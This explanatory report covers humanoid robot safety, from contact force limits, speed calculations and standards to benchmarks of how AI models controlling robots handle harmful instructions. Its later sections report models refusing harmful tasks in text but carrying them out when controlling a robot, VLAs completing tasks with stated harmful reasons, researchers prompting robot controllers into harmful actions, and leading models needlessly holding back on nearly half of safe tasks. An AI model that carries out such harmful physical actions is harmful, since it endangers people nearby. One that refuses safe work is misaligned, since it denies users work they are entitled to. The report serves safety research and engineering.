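| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm |

A force of 140 newtons (N) is about the weight of 14 kilograms. Pressure has its own limits, and a contact has to satisfy both the force and pressure limits. A padded elbow might easily meet the pressure limit but still push too hard, while a sharp corner can exceed the pressure limit even when the force is within its limit.

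Only the pressure limits are pain thresholds, though people often describe the force limits that way too. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains where both sets of limits came from. For the pressures, researchers in Mainz pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 adults until the feeling of pressure turned into pain. The pressure limits are the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers already felt some pain at that level. The force limits came from a review of 180 publications and mark the onset of injuries too slight to reach grade 1, "minor", on the Abbreviated Injury Scale that doctors use. A robot that slightly exceeds a limit will therefore probably cause pain or a bruise and nothing worse.

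The force limits are less well founded than the pressure limits. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, by Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, calls most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 preliminary. Another DGUV report says that they rest on a literature survey and that nobody had verified them on human subjects, a description that fits the force limits better than the pressure limits. That report derives replacements from tests on more than 100 people using a pendulum and a pressing device, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 still has the old values.

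### From force to speed

A designer needs to know how fast a robot may move, so the standard converts force into speed with a simple model of a collision. It treats the robot and the struck body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent the soft tissue. When the tissue is squeezed hardest, both masses are moving at the same speed. By then the collision has turned an energy of ½μv² into compression, where v is the speed at which the two met and μ is their reduced mass:

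μ = m_R · m_H / (m_R + m_H)

A spring pressed with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F / √(μk)

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) confirms that the standard's body model gives the chest a stiffness of 25 N/mm, an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a force limit of 140 N. The limit doubles to 280 N for a free impact. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms has a reduced mass of 4.44 kilograms, so it may move at up to 0.84 metres per second. An 80-kilogram robot that walks into someone has a reduced mass of 26.7 kilograms, so it may move at up to 0.34 metres per second, about a quarter of ordinary walking pace.

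| What hits the chest | Person can recoil | Person is trapped |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, 5 kg | 0.84 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| The same arm holding a 22.7 kg box | 0.44 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Whole robot, 80 kg | 0.34 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Whole robot, 129 kg | 0.32 m/s | 0.08 m/s |

The last column uses the lower force limit and treats the trapped person as immovable, so μ is the robot's mass. Zanella and colleagues recommend this because the standard's method lowers the force limit for a trapped person but still calculates as though the body could move away. For the 80-kilogram robot, the standard's method would permit 0.17 metres per second, which is about 70% too fast if the person can't move. Even ordinary robot arms have to move slowly where they could trap a hand. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) gives permissible speeds of 0.13 and 0.16 metres per second for two common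 models.

The standard also lets a designer estimate a robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its load. This makes some sense for an arm bolted to a table, whose lower joints hardly move. For an 80-kilogram humanoid, it would raise the speed limit to 0.40 metres per second even though the whole robot moves. Zanella and colleagues note that, even for arms, this estimate can make the limit too low in some positions and too high in others.

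The speed in the formula is the speed of the robot relative to the person, so the person's own movement counts. If someone walks briskly into a stationary 80-kilogram robot, the impact exceeds the chest limit. Designers cannot prevent that, but it is a reason to leave some margin below the limit when people are likely to be moving.

### The energy of a fall

An 80-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres releases about 700 joules (80 × 9.81 × 0.9). The chest limit of 280 N corresponds to 1.6 joules stored in the tissue, about 450 times less.

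The person wouldn't absorb all 700 joules, since some of the energy goes into the floor and the robot's joints. In the collision model, a 40-kilogram body that is free to recoil absorbs a third of the energy, which is still about 150 times the limit, and someone lying under the robot can't recoil. These multiples don't predict how bad the injury would be, because the spring model doesn't hold for such violent impacts, but they show that padding alone won't bring a fall within the contact limits. Making the robot lighter doesn't solve the problem either, since a 35-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.6 metres still releases about 200 joules. The contact limits can therefore govern a humanoid only while it stays on its feet.

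### Where the limits fit humanoids badly

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 hazardous events involving humanoids from research papers, industrial reports and online videos. Of these, 37 were blows from an arm, torso or leg, or pinches during handovers, which are the contacts for which the limits work best. Another 38 were falls onto a person, dropped objects or injuries from tools. The collection is too small and too dependent on what people chose to film or publish to give accident rates, but it suggests that a maker who tests only for blows and pinches will miss many hazards.

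Tools shrink the area of contact. The pressure limit for a free impact on the breastbone is 240 N per square centimetre, so if a 5-kilogram arm holds a screwdriver with a 0.1-square-centimetre tip, the tip may press with only 24 N, and the permissible speed drops from 0.84 to 0.07 metres per second. A general-purpose robot may pick up a sponge and then a screwdriver, so it would need a new speed limit each time it changed objects. DGUV's guide advises against using power and force limiting at all with large, angular or heavy workpieces.

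A humanoid can also touch someone in several places at once. When it lifts a patient, its arms and chest may press on the patient's back, thighs and shoulders for half a minute. Zanella and colleagues say that existing standards do little to address sustained contact. The standard model also has only one contact and one spring, so five contacts could each stay within their own limits while the robot squeezed the person much too hard overall.

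Furniture makes trapping common in homes, and moving slowly doesn't always help. An 80-kilogram robot that leans on someone with 18% of its weight exceeds the 140 N limit for a trapped chest even if it is hardly moving. This might happen while it tries to regain its balance. DGUV's guide requires that a trapped person always have a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. On a humanoid, releasing the joints could bring the rest of its weight down on the trapped person.

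The Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, and the model wrongly allows a robot to move faster around children. A light body recoils more easily, so replacing the 40 kilograms with 10 and changing nothing else raises the permissible speed of an 80-kilogram robot from 0.34 to 0.59 metres per second. Children need lower force limits, which the standard doesn't supply. Height matters too, because a hand that would brush an adult's hip can hit a four-year-old in the face, where the limit is 65 N. For frail people, the main danger may be falling after the contact, since a push that causes no pain can still knock over an 85-year-old and break a hip.

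Factories deal with many of these problems by controlling the surroundings. DGUV's guide tells companies to arrange the workplace so the robot can't reach anyone's head, employ qualified operators, keep other people out of the area and repeat the measurements after a program change. None of this is practical in a shop or a living room, and the guide explicitly doesn't cover household robots. Measurement is also difficult when a robot has no fixed set of movements. An engineer can test the twenty most likely collisions of a welding arm, but can't list those of a robot that someone may ask to do anything.

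A robot must move much more slowly if it can't tell which part of a person's body it might hit. Zanella and colleagues calculated that an unloaded arm with an effective mass of about 5.5 kilograms would have to stay below 0.15 metres per second if any collision might involve the face, and below 0.10 if the person might also be trapped. If the robot could reliably tell that it might only touch an arm or the torso of someone who was free to move, it could go more than ten times faster. That gain in speed is the commercial reason for giving robots better perception of people.

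### Digit 5 and FORT

Agility has the most concrete plan for putting a heavy walking robot among workers without a cage. Its humanoid, Digit 5, crouches or sits when someone comes close. It weighs 129 kilograms and can lift 22.7 kilograms, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. An AI system uses several sensors to look for people, and the robot signals what it is about to do with lights and sounds. A separate safety controller makes it respond if someone gets too near.

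The separation is sensible because engineers can build and test a simple controller to a high grade. But if the AI mistakes a kneeling worker for a pallet and gives the wrong instruction, the controller will still carry it out as designed.

Agility has therefore brought in FORT Robotics, which makes wireless safety controls. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a handheld pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot at once, and systems that give Digit information beyond what its own sensors provide. The pendant is a valuable backup because it works even if the robot fails to recognise a person, but it requires an alert supervisor, and one person can't watch 500 robots. After the pendant sends the stop command, a heavy biped also still has to stop without falling.

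Agility expects to put Digit 5 on general sale by the end of 2027, after a period of early access. It also expects the robot to carry the CE mark that machines need for sale in the European Union. Until then, the evidence that Digit 5 can work safely without a cage consists mostly of Agility's own description. Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* reports that a US-recognised testing laboratory approved an earlier Digit on one customer's production line, but that approval doesn't show that the heavier Digit 5 can work safely without barriers.

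### NVIDIA's Halos

Agility is also the first humanoid maker to use Halos for Robotics, a set of safety hardware, software and services that the chipmaker NVIDIA launched on 22 June 2026. It is built on a computer called IGX Thor, which runs the AI and contains a "safety island", a small processor with its own power supply and clock. NVIDIA describes the island as "SIL 3 capable", meaning that a designer can use it in a SIL 3 safety function if the sensors, software and motors also qualify. Containing the chip is not enough to show that a robot detects people to SIL 3.

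The certificates are also narrower than they may sound. According to CyberGuy's *Humanoid robots just got a workplace safety system*, the German testing company TÜV SÜD has certified the operating software, Halos Core, to the car industry's standard, ISO 26262. The robot version is in early access for registered developers. In an announcement that Hernández Dalas (2026) reproduces in *NVIDIA releases Halos, a full-stack safety system for robotics*, NVIDIA says that another testing company, TÜV Rheinland, "is inspecting" the computer and software for certification readiness. NVIDIA cites 18,000 engineering years of work on vehicle safety as a head start. Much of that work, such as detecting hardware faults, should carry over to robots, but recognising pedestrians from a car is less useful preparation for tracking a hand reaching towards a gripper.

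Halos also includes open-source software that monitors a site through cameras on the building. One program tracks people and machines, and another checks for blocked cameras, poor light and scenes unlike the training data. The safety island then determines whether a robot should stop, slow down or carry on. Business Report, summarising a Bloomberg article, describes combining onboard and external sensing as a form of redundancy, so that one system can compensate when the other makes an error.

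In NVIDIA's own example, an autonomous forklift often stops inside a trailer because its sensors mistake the walls and cargo for obstacles. When the building's cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the system temporarily switches off the forklift's onboard protection so that it can work at full speed. If the cameras have missed someone, the onboard protection can't prevent a collision. The software switches it back on if it detects a blocked camera or failed lighting, but it may not detect that the AI has overlooked a person in a clear picture. Cameras that can only slow or stop a robot are a much safer addition, because the robot's own protection still works when they miss someone.

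| System | Independent approval | Availability in December 2026 | What rests on the maker's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Digit, at one customer's line | Yes, from a US-recognised laboratory | In use | How far the approval applies elsewhere |
| Digit 5 | Final certification still to come | Planned for 2027 | That it can work beside people without a cage |
| FORT's pendant and site sensors with Digit 5 | No rating announced for the combination | Planned for 2027 | That the added layers make a whole fleet safe |
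| Halos computer and core software | Car certificate for the core software; robot inspection under way in June | Early access | That work on cars carries over to robots |
| Halos building cameras | TÜV Rheinland inspected a concept for loading trailers | Early access | That output and safety both improve |

NVIDIA also runs an accredited laboratory that inspects how customers have built Halos into their products, and outside certification companies then issue the final certificate. This could save small makers a lot of work. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (2026) compares the intended effect to an "Intel Inside" sticker. Such a label would assure buyers about only part of the robot, and NVIDIA, which does the first inspection, also sells that part.

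### Should AI perception carry a safety function?

Michael Bearman accepts that AI can make warehouses more productive but argues that it should never be responsible for safety (*Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, EHS Today, 2026). The case for this view is strong because a neural network can overlook a person even when every component is working. It may miss the same person in every frame because a crouching figure in a grey coat looks like a sack.

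The required reliability is also very high. DGUV's guide specifies PL d for the safety functions of robots that may touch people, which means at most one dangerous failure per million hours. A robot that meets people ten times an hour could therefore overlook someone at most once in ten million meetings. At that rate of meetings, a detector that is right 99.9% of the time would overlook someone about every 100 hours. That is 10,000 times as often as the limit allows, although not every miss leads to a collision.

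NVIDIA replies that traditional safety equipment was built for structured places and that "AI-driven safety is the key" once robots leave them. This argument has some merit. A typical safety laser scanner sweeps a flat plane near the floor, so it reacts to a parked trolley just as it does to a foot, and it can miss someone leaning in above the beam. A robot that stops for every object will hardly move in a busy shop. To hand someone a cup, a robot has to identify the person's hand, and only trained perception can currently do that in an open space.

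Agility Robotics takes a middle position. It wants makers to measure how well their AI performs, detect its failures and tell customers what risk remains. It also wants them to keep monitoring robots at work, in case a model is used in new conditions or gets worse over time. This is reasonable, but monitoring reveals some problems only after a robot has failed to detect a person.

A common compromise is to let AI make a robot more cautious but never less. This rules out most of what makers want from AI. If a robot walks at 1.4 metres per second because its cameras detect that the aisle is empty, the cameras are performing a safety function, even if the maker doesn't call it one. Under this rule, an 80-kilogram humanoid that might meet someone would have to keep to about 0.34 metres per second and take nearly two and a half minutes to walk 50 metres. It would have to go even slower if it might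 hit someone's face or trap them, and it could still fall on them.

Bearman's rule would keep heavy walking robots away from people for now and leave open spaces to light or wheeled machines. That seems right for homes. In a warehouse with trained staff and a known layout, a maker might eventually justify relying on AI for detection, provided that it measured misses on that site and kept a simpler sensor working at close range. Homes are far more varied. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) cites Erikk Cass of iMerit, who points to children, pets, changing light and half-hidden objects, and thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in the systems they need to learn from such cases. iMerit supplies training data to AI developers, so Cass has a reason to stress the gap. But half-hidden children are common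 in living rooms, and a maker that wants to rely on cameras there should publish how often the cameras miss one.

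## Refusing harmful instructions and filtering dangerous movements

A robot that keeps within every limit on speed and force can still hurt people by doing the wrong job well. It might pour bleach into a drinking cup without spilling a drop, or hand a knife to a toddler slowly and handle first. Roboticists call protection against this semantic safety, because it depends on what the objects are and who is there. The cause may be a malicious user, a careless one or the robot's own misreading of the scene. (Orders to use force on someone raise the further question of who may give them.)

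A robot can cause harm by moving clumsily or by skilfully carrying out a harmful job, and the two problems need different remedies. Makers rely mainly on trained judgement and written rules to keep robots from doing harmful jobs. They can also add a safety filter, a program that corrects dangerous movement commands just before they reach the motors.

### From an instruction to a movement

Many of the newer robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned policy that turns camera images and a request in ordinary language into movements. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has learned from web pages and pictures to answer questions about images, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a VLA on a real arm. Each output was seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its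 orientation and one for open or closed. After the arm moved, the cameras delivered new images and the cycle repeated, twice a second. A humanoid needs many more numbers, since a single hand may have 22 movable joints.

Chatbots are trained to refuse harmful requests by writing that they won't help. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs movements instead of text, so the closest it can come to refusing is to keep the robot still. Ordinary training recordings show robots completing tasks, so they don't teach the model to stop when a task is harmful.

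Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested whether the reason given for a task affects whether a robot carries it out. They attached either a harmless or a harmful reason to each of five simulated kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove. The VLA π0.5 completed 97% of the tasks with harmless reasons and 95 to 97% of those with harmful ones, even when the instruction stated the harm outright. A second VLA failed all 560 runs that included a reason, whether harmful or harmless, because it could not handle the extra sentence. A tester who tried only the harmful requests would have mistaken these failures for refusals.

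A maker can screen instructions with a separate text guard before they reach the VLA. The guards in this study caught most requests that stated the harm bluntly but few that only implied it. Human readers recognised the intent in most of the implied requests.

To distinguish refusal from incompetence, Chen and colleagues built pairs of tasks that need the same movements, one safe and one dangerous. They trained four VLAs on only the safe tasks. As the models got better at these, they also got better at the matching dangerous tasks. On the real arm, with 100 trials for each instruction, the VLA completed 46% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. It handed something dangerous to a soft mannequin representing a baby in 82 of 100 trials.

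They then added recordings in which the arm approaches the objects and withdraws. Completion of the dangerous tasks fell to 0.4%, with no loss of performance on the safe tasks. This is the most encouraging result in the field, but the refusal examples seem to have come from the same kinds of scenario as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures occurred mainly where the safe and dangerous versions looked or sounded alike, which suggests that the models had partly learned to recognise particular scenes. They may therefore miss many dangers in a home that were not in the recordings.

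Another approach is to put a model that can talk in charge of the VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced such a system, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, in July. Its reasoning model talks to the user, plans the steps and calls the VLA to carry out each one. It can refuse in words, and it can decline to pass a step to the VLA.

### ASIMOV and robot constitutions

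Researchers can test a reasoning model's judgement by describing a situation and asking whether a proposed instruction is undesirable. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind released a benchmark of this kind, ASIMOV, in March 2025 with the paper *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. It draws on hospital injury reports and on photographs that an image generator has edited to add a hazard, such as a small child beside the robot. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, of which people labelled 1,140. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 83.6% of the time, while guessing would score about 50%.

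Sermanet and colleagues also tried to improve that judgement with robot constitutions, which are sets of plain-language rules given to the model before each decision. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics are a short example. To produce longer ones, a model describes an accident that could happen in a pictured scene and writes a rule that would have prevented it. A program then merges the rules, and the model generates cases that break the rules and amends the rules accordingly. During use, the model checks whether an instruction violates the constitution.

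The constitution with the best overall score had 128 rules and ran to almost 300,000 characters. It raised agreement from 83.6% to 87.7%, compared with 85.1% for Asimov's laws and 88.8% for a two-line constitution of under 1,000 characters.

The long constitution helped in another test, where the researchers reversed the model's sense of good and bad but told it to obey its constitution. Agreement was 33.6% without a constitution, 61.3% with the two-line one and 80.9% with the long one. The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is the average of the results from this test and the normal one. Long constitutions therefore seem to help more when a model is corrupted than when it is sound.

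Even with 87.7% of judgements correct, about one in eight is wrong. Some mistakes are harmless, as when a model forbade cutting a banana because its rules protected fragile items. But Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution can guarantee the intended outcome.

Researchers have also prompted the models that control commercial robots to take harmful physical actions. Sermanet and colleagues propose having a separate model check every command, and they tested this on seven dangerous driving commands. The checker caught five with a plain question and all seven with the best prompts. Seven commands are too few to establish a success rate, and the checker must also be inaccessible to the attacker.

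The second, harder version of the benchmark, presented in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), contains 319 written scenarios, 287 videos and 164 images paired with a physical limit, such as the heaviest load the robot can lift. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the written scenarios. On video, accuracy was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1. When the models had to point to objects that the robot could handle within its limits, they violated the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Smaller models mostly did worse, which is a problem because robots need fast models that fit on their own computers.

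Google DeepMind added a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. It tests whether a reasoning model refuses to pass unsafe steps to a VLA, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when it is uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's newest reasoning model halted a humanoid when somebody came near and had it resume once the area was clear. But the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids customers from using the model for safety-critical work, and *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* (Google DeepMind) describes the detection of people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A robot maker therefore can't present this model as a safety function, even if it scores well on ASIMOV-Agentic.

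### When the model has the controls

The newest large test of judgement, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the best models are too cautious. It gave 16 models 1,632 tasks in November. Each model could proceed, refuse, ask a question or proceed with precautions. In tasks that unfolded over several images, it could also recover from a mistake or call a human. To pass, a model had to choose the right response, identify the hazard and propose a workable next action.

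Claude Opus 5.5 came first, passing 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the longer ones. It never agreed to a harmful goal. GPT-6 Astra was close behind on the single-image tasks, where it agreed to 0.4% of harmful goals, compared with 1.3% in the longer tasks. But Opus 5.5 needlessly held back in 49.2% of the safe single-image tasks, and Astra in 41.7%. Some models built specially for robots agreed to harmful goals too readily. One version of RoboBrain 2.0 agreed to 83.5% of those in the longer tasks.

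RoboHarm, an October 2026 benchmark, produced very different results for the same leading models. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five harmful tasks, first as text and then with control of a simulated two-armed robot. One task was to stab a doll. The other four sounded like ordinary chores. One of these, for example, was to put a can on a burner, but the can held compressed air.

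| How the model met the task | Refused |
|---|---|
| A user asks for written instructions | 73% |
| The model reads that it controls a robot and writes a plan | 84% |
| It writes a program that moves the robot | 25% |
| It sees camera images and commands gripper positions | 19% |
| The same, with a list naming the objects | 18% |
| It sees camera images and commands joint angles | 19% |

The researchers then ran six of the models on a real robot. When the models controlled it by commanding gripper positions, they refused in 18% of 612 trials. Three of them also controlled it by commanding joint angles, and refused in 41% of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol never refused on the real robot, although it had refused every text request.

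The two benchmarks are probably measuring different things. EmbodiSafety lists "refuse" among the possible answers, which hints that something may be wrong, while RoboHarm only gives the model a task. RoboHarm's dangers are also subtler, but that can't fully explain the difference, because the same models refused the same tasks much more often in text. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly found that every model tested was less likely to refuse when asked to locate something in a picture than when asked a question about it. A high score on written questions is therefore weak evidence that a robot will refuse harmful instructions.

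The transcripts show several kinds of failure. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll. No model mentioned pressure, fire or explosion in any of the 174 runs where it complied with the burner task, although the same models cite these dangers in text. In another task, which involved two cleaning products that are dangerous to mix, Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 trials and tried to mix the products in 18 of those 21. Only 12 of 214 refusals came after the robot had started, so the models seem to consider harm at the start and seldom afterwards.

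Each RoboHarm task had only one wording, and the robot was not a humanoid. Exact percentages will vary with the task, but a fall from 73% to 19% is too large for such details to explain.

### How a safety filter works

A filter doesn't try to judge the job. The usual mathematical tool is a control barrier function, written h(x), where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as their positions. An engineer chooses h so that it is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then enforces one condition on every movement:

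dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h is changing, and α is a positive constant. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the boundary, where h is large, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all on it. If the condition always holds, h never drops below its starting value times e^(−αt), which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

When the controller commands a movement u_cmd, the filter looks for the movement u closest to it that satisfies the condition:

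minimise ‖u − u_cmd‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

A command that already satisfies the condition goes through unchanged.

Suppose an arm moves straight towards a person who is standing still. Let h be the distance d between them and set α to 2 per second. If the arm approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ 2d. At 0.5 metres the arm may approach at no more than 1 metre per second, and at 0.1 metres at no more than 0.2. If the controller commands 1.5 metres per second at 0.5 metres, the filter reduces it to 1. It doesn't change any sideways movement, because that doesn't bring the arm closer.

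If α is too high, the filter will require the robot to brake harder than it can. With α set to 2, an arm approaching at 1 metre per second from half a metre away has to brake at 2 metres per second squared to stay within the limit. Doubling α to 4 would allow 2 metres per second at the same distance but require braking at 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the acceleration of a falling object.

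If the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the condition at half a metre becomes v ≤ 1 − 1.6, so the arm has to retreat at 0.6 metres per second. A humanoid with its back to a wall can't do that, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also depends on correct sensor readings and on motors that carry out the filter's commands, so engineers add a margin to the distance. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a test in which such a margin kept a delivery robot from touching a pedestrian, and the filter soon brought the barrier value back above zero.

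Filtering movements is harder on humanoids because correcting an arm or a foot can upset their balance. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tests a safety filter on a simulated humanoid, using an imperfect model of the robot's dynamics. The filter kept the left hand clear of the torso and the feet clear of each other throughout, whereas without it the hand would have gone more than 5 centimetres into the torso and the feet more than 3 centimetres into each other.

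Researchers rolled a yoga ball at 1.1 metres per second towards a real Unitree G1, which had to dodge it using only its built-in laser scanner. *Layered Safety* (2026) reports that combining a filter that plans ahead with one that reacts quickly worked best. The ball was slower than a person walking normally, and faster threats are much harder to avoid. In *BARE* (2026), an operator attacked a G1 with kicks, thrusts and thrown discs. The robot used a trained dodging policy instead of a filter. It escaped contact and kept its balance in 57% of trials, even though external cameras tracked every object for it.

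### Harm made of permitted movements

Judgement handles the meaning of instructions and filtering handles the robot's motion, but the two together do not cover every hazard. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes such a combination, with reasoning about safety at the higher level and collision avoidance at the lower level. Google DeepMind compares its layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident happens only if a hazard passes through all of them.

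The comparison works only for hazards that each slice could stop. Suppose the judgement layer misses one harmful request in ten and the filter misses one dangerous movement in ten. If a user tells the robot to swing a pan at someone, either layer could stop it, and if their errors are independent, both will fail one time in a hundred. If the user tells it to pour bleach into a cup, the filter will not stop it because the pouring movement is not dangerous, so the failure rate is one in ten, the same as with no filter.

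Many household tasks are like this.

| Task | Why a distance filter allows it | What makes it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Pour bleach into a drinking cup | Nobody is near the arm | Someone will drink from the cup later |
| Put a spray can on a lit burner | The robot touches only the can | The can may burst after the robot has left |
| Offer a guest a peanut biscuit | The hand moves slowly and stops in time | The guest has an allergy |
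| Leave a toy on the top stair | The stairs are empty | Someone will come down in the dark |
| Lock the cellar door | The robot touches only the door | A child is in the cellar |

Engineers can express some safety rules about particular objects and people as limits on distance or direction. Once a vision model has labelled a knife and a child, a filter can keep them a metre apart or stop the blade from pointing at anybody. These limits are worth adding, but the filter, like Digit 5's safety controller, can't correct a mistaken label. It also can't stop a robot from pouring bleach into a cup without blocking safe tasks, since pouring it into a bucket takes nearly the same movement.

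A constitution can forbid putting poison in cups, but to follow that rule the model must read the label, recognise the cup and connect the two as it pours. Claude Fable 5.1's trials with the cleaning products show that reading the labels isn't enough. The guest's allergy and the child in the cellar may not be visible to the robot. A user, or the robot's own planner, can also split a harmful job into steps that each look harmless. A check that considers one instruction at a time would allow the robot to take a toy out of its box, set it down on the stair and turn off the light.

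Making the model more cautious can also make it refuse safe tasks, and owners who keep meeting pointless refusals will look for a way to switch them off. A robot that needlessly holds back on nearly half of the safe tasks in the benchmarks would probably do so less often in a real kitchen, because the benchmarks contain an unusual number of risky scenes. Refusing halfway through a job can also be dangerous, so a robot needs a safe way to finish if it is holding a pan of hot oil or supporting someone getting out of a bath.

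Nobody demands proof that a human carer will never confuse two bottles, and defenders of the combined approach can fairly argue that robots shouldn't need it either. But a carer's mistake harms one household, while robots that run the same model are likely to make the same mistake wherever they meet the same bottle. Robots also still fall well short of human carers, few of whom would put a can of compressed air on a lit burner when asked.

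For now, the more dependable protection is to limit what the robot can get hold of. Owners can lock up bleach and medicines. A maker can restrict the robot to a list of approved objects and jobs, so that it only has to recognise a plate rather than foresee every misuse of a spray can. Recognition will sometimes fail, and someone who breaks into the robot's network might remove the list along with every other safeguard. A robot that handles only dishes and laundry is also hardly general-purpose. A maker that wants to sell a robot with wider uses should test refusals with the model controlling the actual robot, on harmful chores that sound harmless, and publish how often the robot carried them out.

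## What standards, certificates and laws require

As of December 2026, makers are not required to publish how often their robots carry out harmful chores. Much of the other safety paperwork for humanoids is also voluntary, although words like "certified" and "compliant" can make it sound compulsory.

A standard is a published document that sets requirements or describes tests, usually written by a committee of companies, laboratories and officials. Conformity means meeting those requirements. The maker can declare conformity itself or pay an outside body to check the product. A certificate is that body's written statement that the product passed. A legal duty is one the state can punish a company for neglecting. A standard becomes compulsory only when a law or a contract makes it so, but customers often insist on it anyway. ZDNet Korea reports that Carole Franklin, who directs standards development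 at the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), told a Korean conference that companies have little choice once a customer or regulator asks for a certificate.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate shows that a given configuration met stated requirements for a stated use when it was assessed. Any of these can be narrower than a buyer expects. In February 2026, the testing company SGS confirmed that a series of robot arms from the Chinese maker Dobot met the cybersecurity requirements of ISO 10218-1, the industrial robot standard, including access control and secure software updates. This confirmation is useful, but a buyer who notices only the standard's number may assume that the assessment also covered how the arm behaves when someone reaches into its path.

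A headline can make a certificate seem to cover more than it does. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1, an arm that lifts 5 kilograms, had passed an assessment to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with all its safety features at PL d. In the title, the company added that this "lays foundation for safe humanoids". The arm's sensors may well be useful on a humanoid, but the assessor examined a machine that doesn't have to balance, so a humanoid maker that bought the same sensors would need a new assessment.

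The stated use is the hardest part for a general-purpose robot. In 2025, ISO revised its industrial robot standard to apply the word "collaborative" to the whole application, meaning the robot together with its task, tools and workplace, instead of to the robot alone. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026) explains that a robot can therefore be safe for one task and unsafe for another in the same building. This is sensible engineering, but a company that buys one robot for forty jobs may need a separate assessment for each.

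### ISO 25785-1 and the robots that fall

No published ISO standard deals specifically with industrial robots that fall when they lose power. The proposal for ISO 25785-1, reproduced in BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, describes the gap. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes machines that balance actively. ISO 13482 covers service robots but excludes industrial sites.

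ISO approved the project in May 2025. According to Franklin, more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and they had met in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul by early 2026. They couldn't easily agree on what a humanoid is, since designs differ in their arms, legs and wheels, so the standard will cover any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. That includes four-legged robots and wheeled ones that balance like a unicyclist, but not a humanoid on a stable four-wheeled base.

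In June 2026 ISO listed the document at stage 30.20, meaning the committee had begun consulting its members on a draft. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, the next steps are a wider round of comments and voting across ISO, and then final approval. Franklin's target is publication around May 2028, which she calls fast for a standard. Robot Today's estimate of 2026 or 2027 looks too early, since the document was still a committee draft in mid-2026.

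The unfinished standard will cover only industrial environments, which ISO defines as workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access. It will therefore not apply to many of the places where people now meet these robots, such as homes, shops and theme parks.

The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid steered entirely by remote control would therefore be exempt, although it could hurt someone just as badly by falling on them. The standard doesn't cover hazards from freezers, special hygiene requirements or dangerous loads such as acids, so it leaves out some warehouse and food-industry jobs that a general-purpose robot might do. A separate second part will cover fitting robots into a particular workplace. The published scope includes "all significant hazards" of intended use and of specified foreseeable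 misuse, but it doesn't mention learned policies. The committee could still write requirements for them, and ISO has set up another group to work on data sets for humanoids.

| Robot and place | Closest ISO standard | State of that standard |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced welding arm | ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 |
| Driverless pallet truck | ISO 3691-4 | Published |
| Walking humanoid in a closed warehouse | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 |
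| Humanoid on a stable wheeled base in that warehouse | ISO 10218 for the arms, ISO 26058-1 for the base | The second is a working draft |
| Walking humanoid in a shop or a home | ISO 13482 | Revision awaiting final approval in June 2026 |
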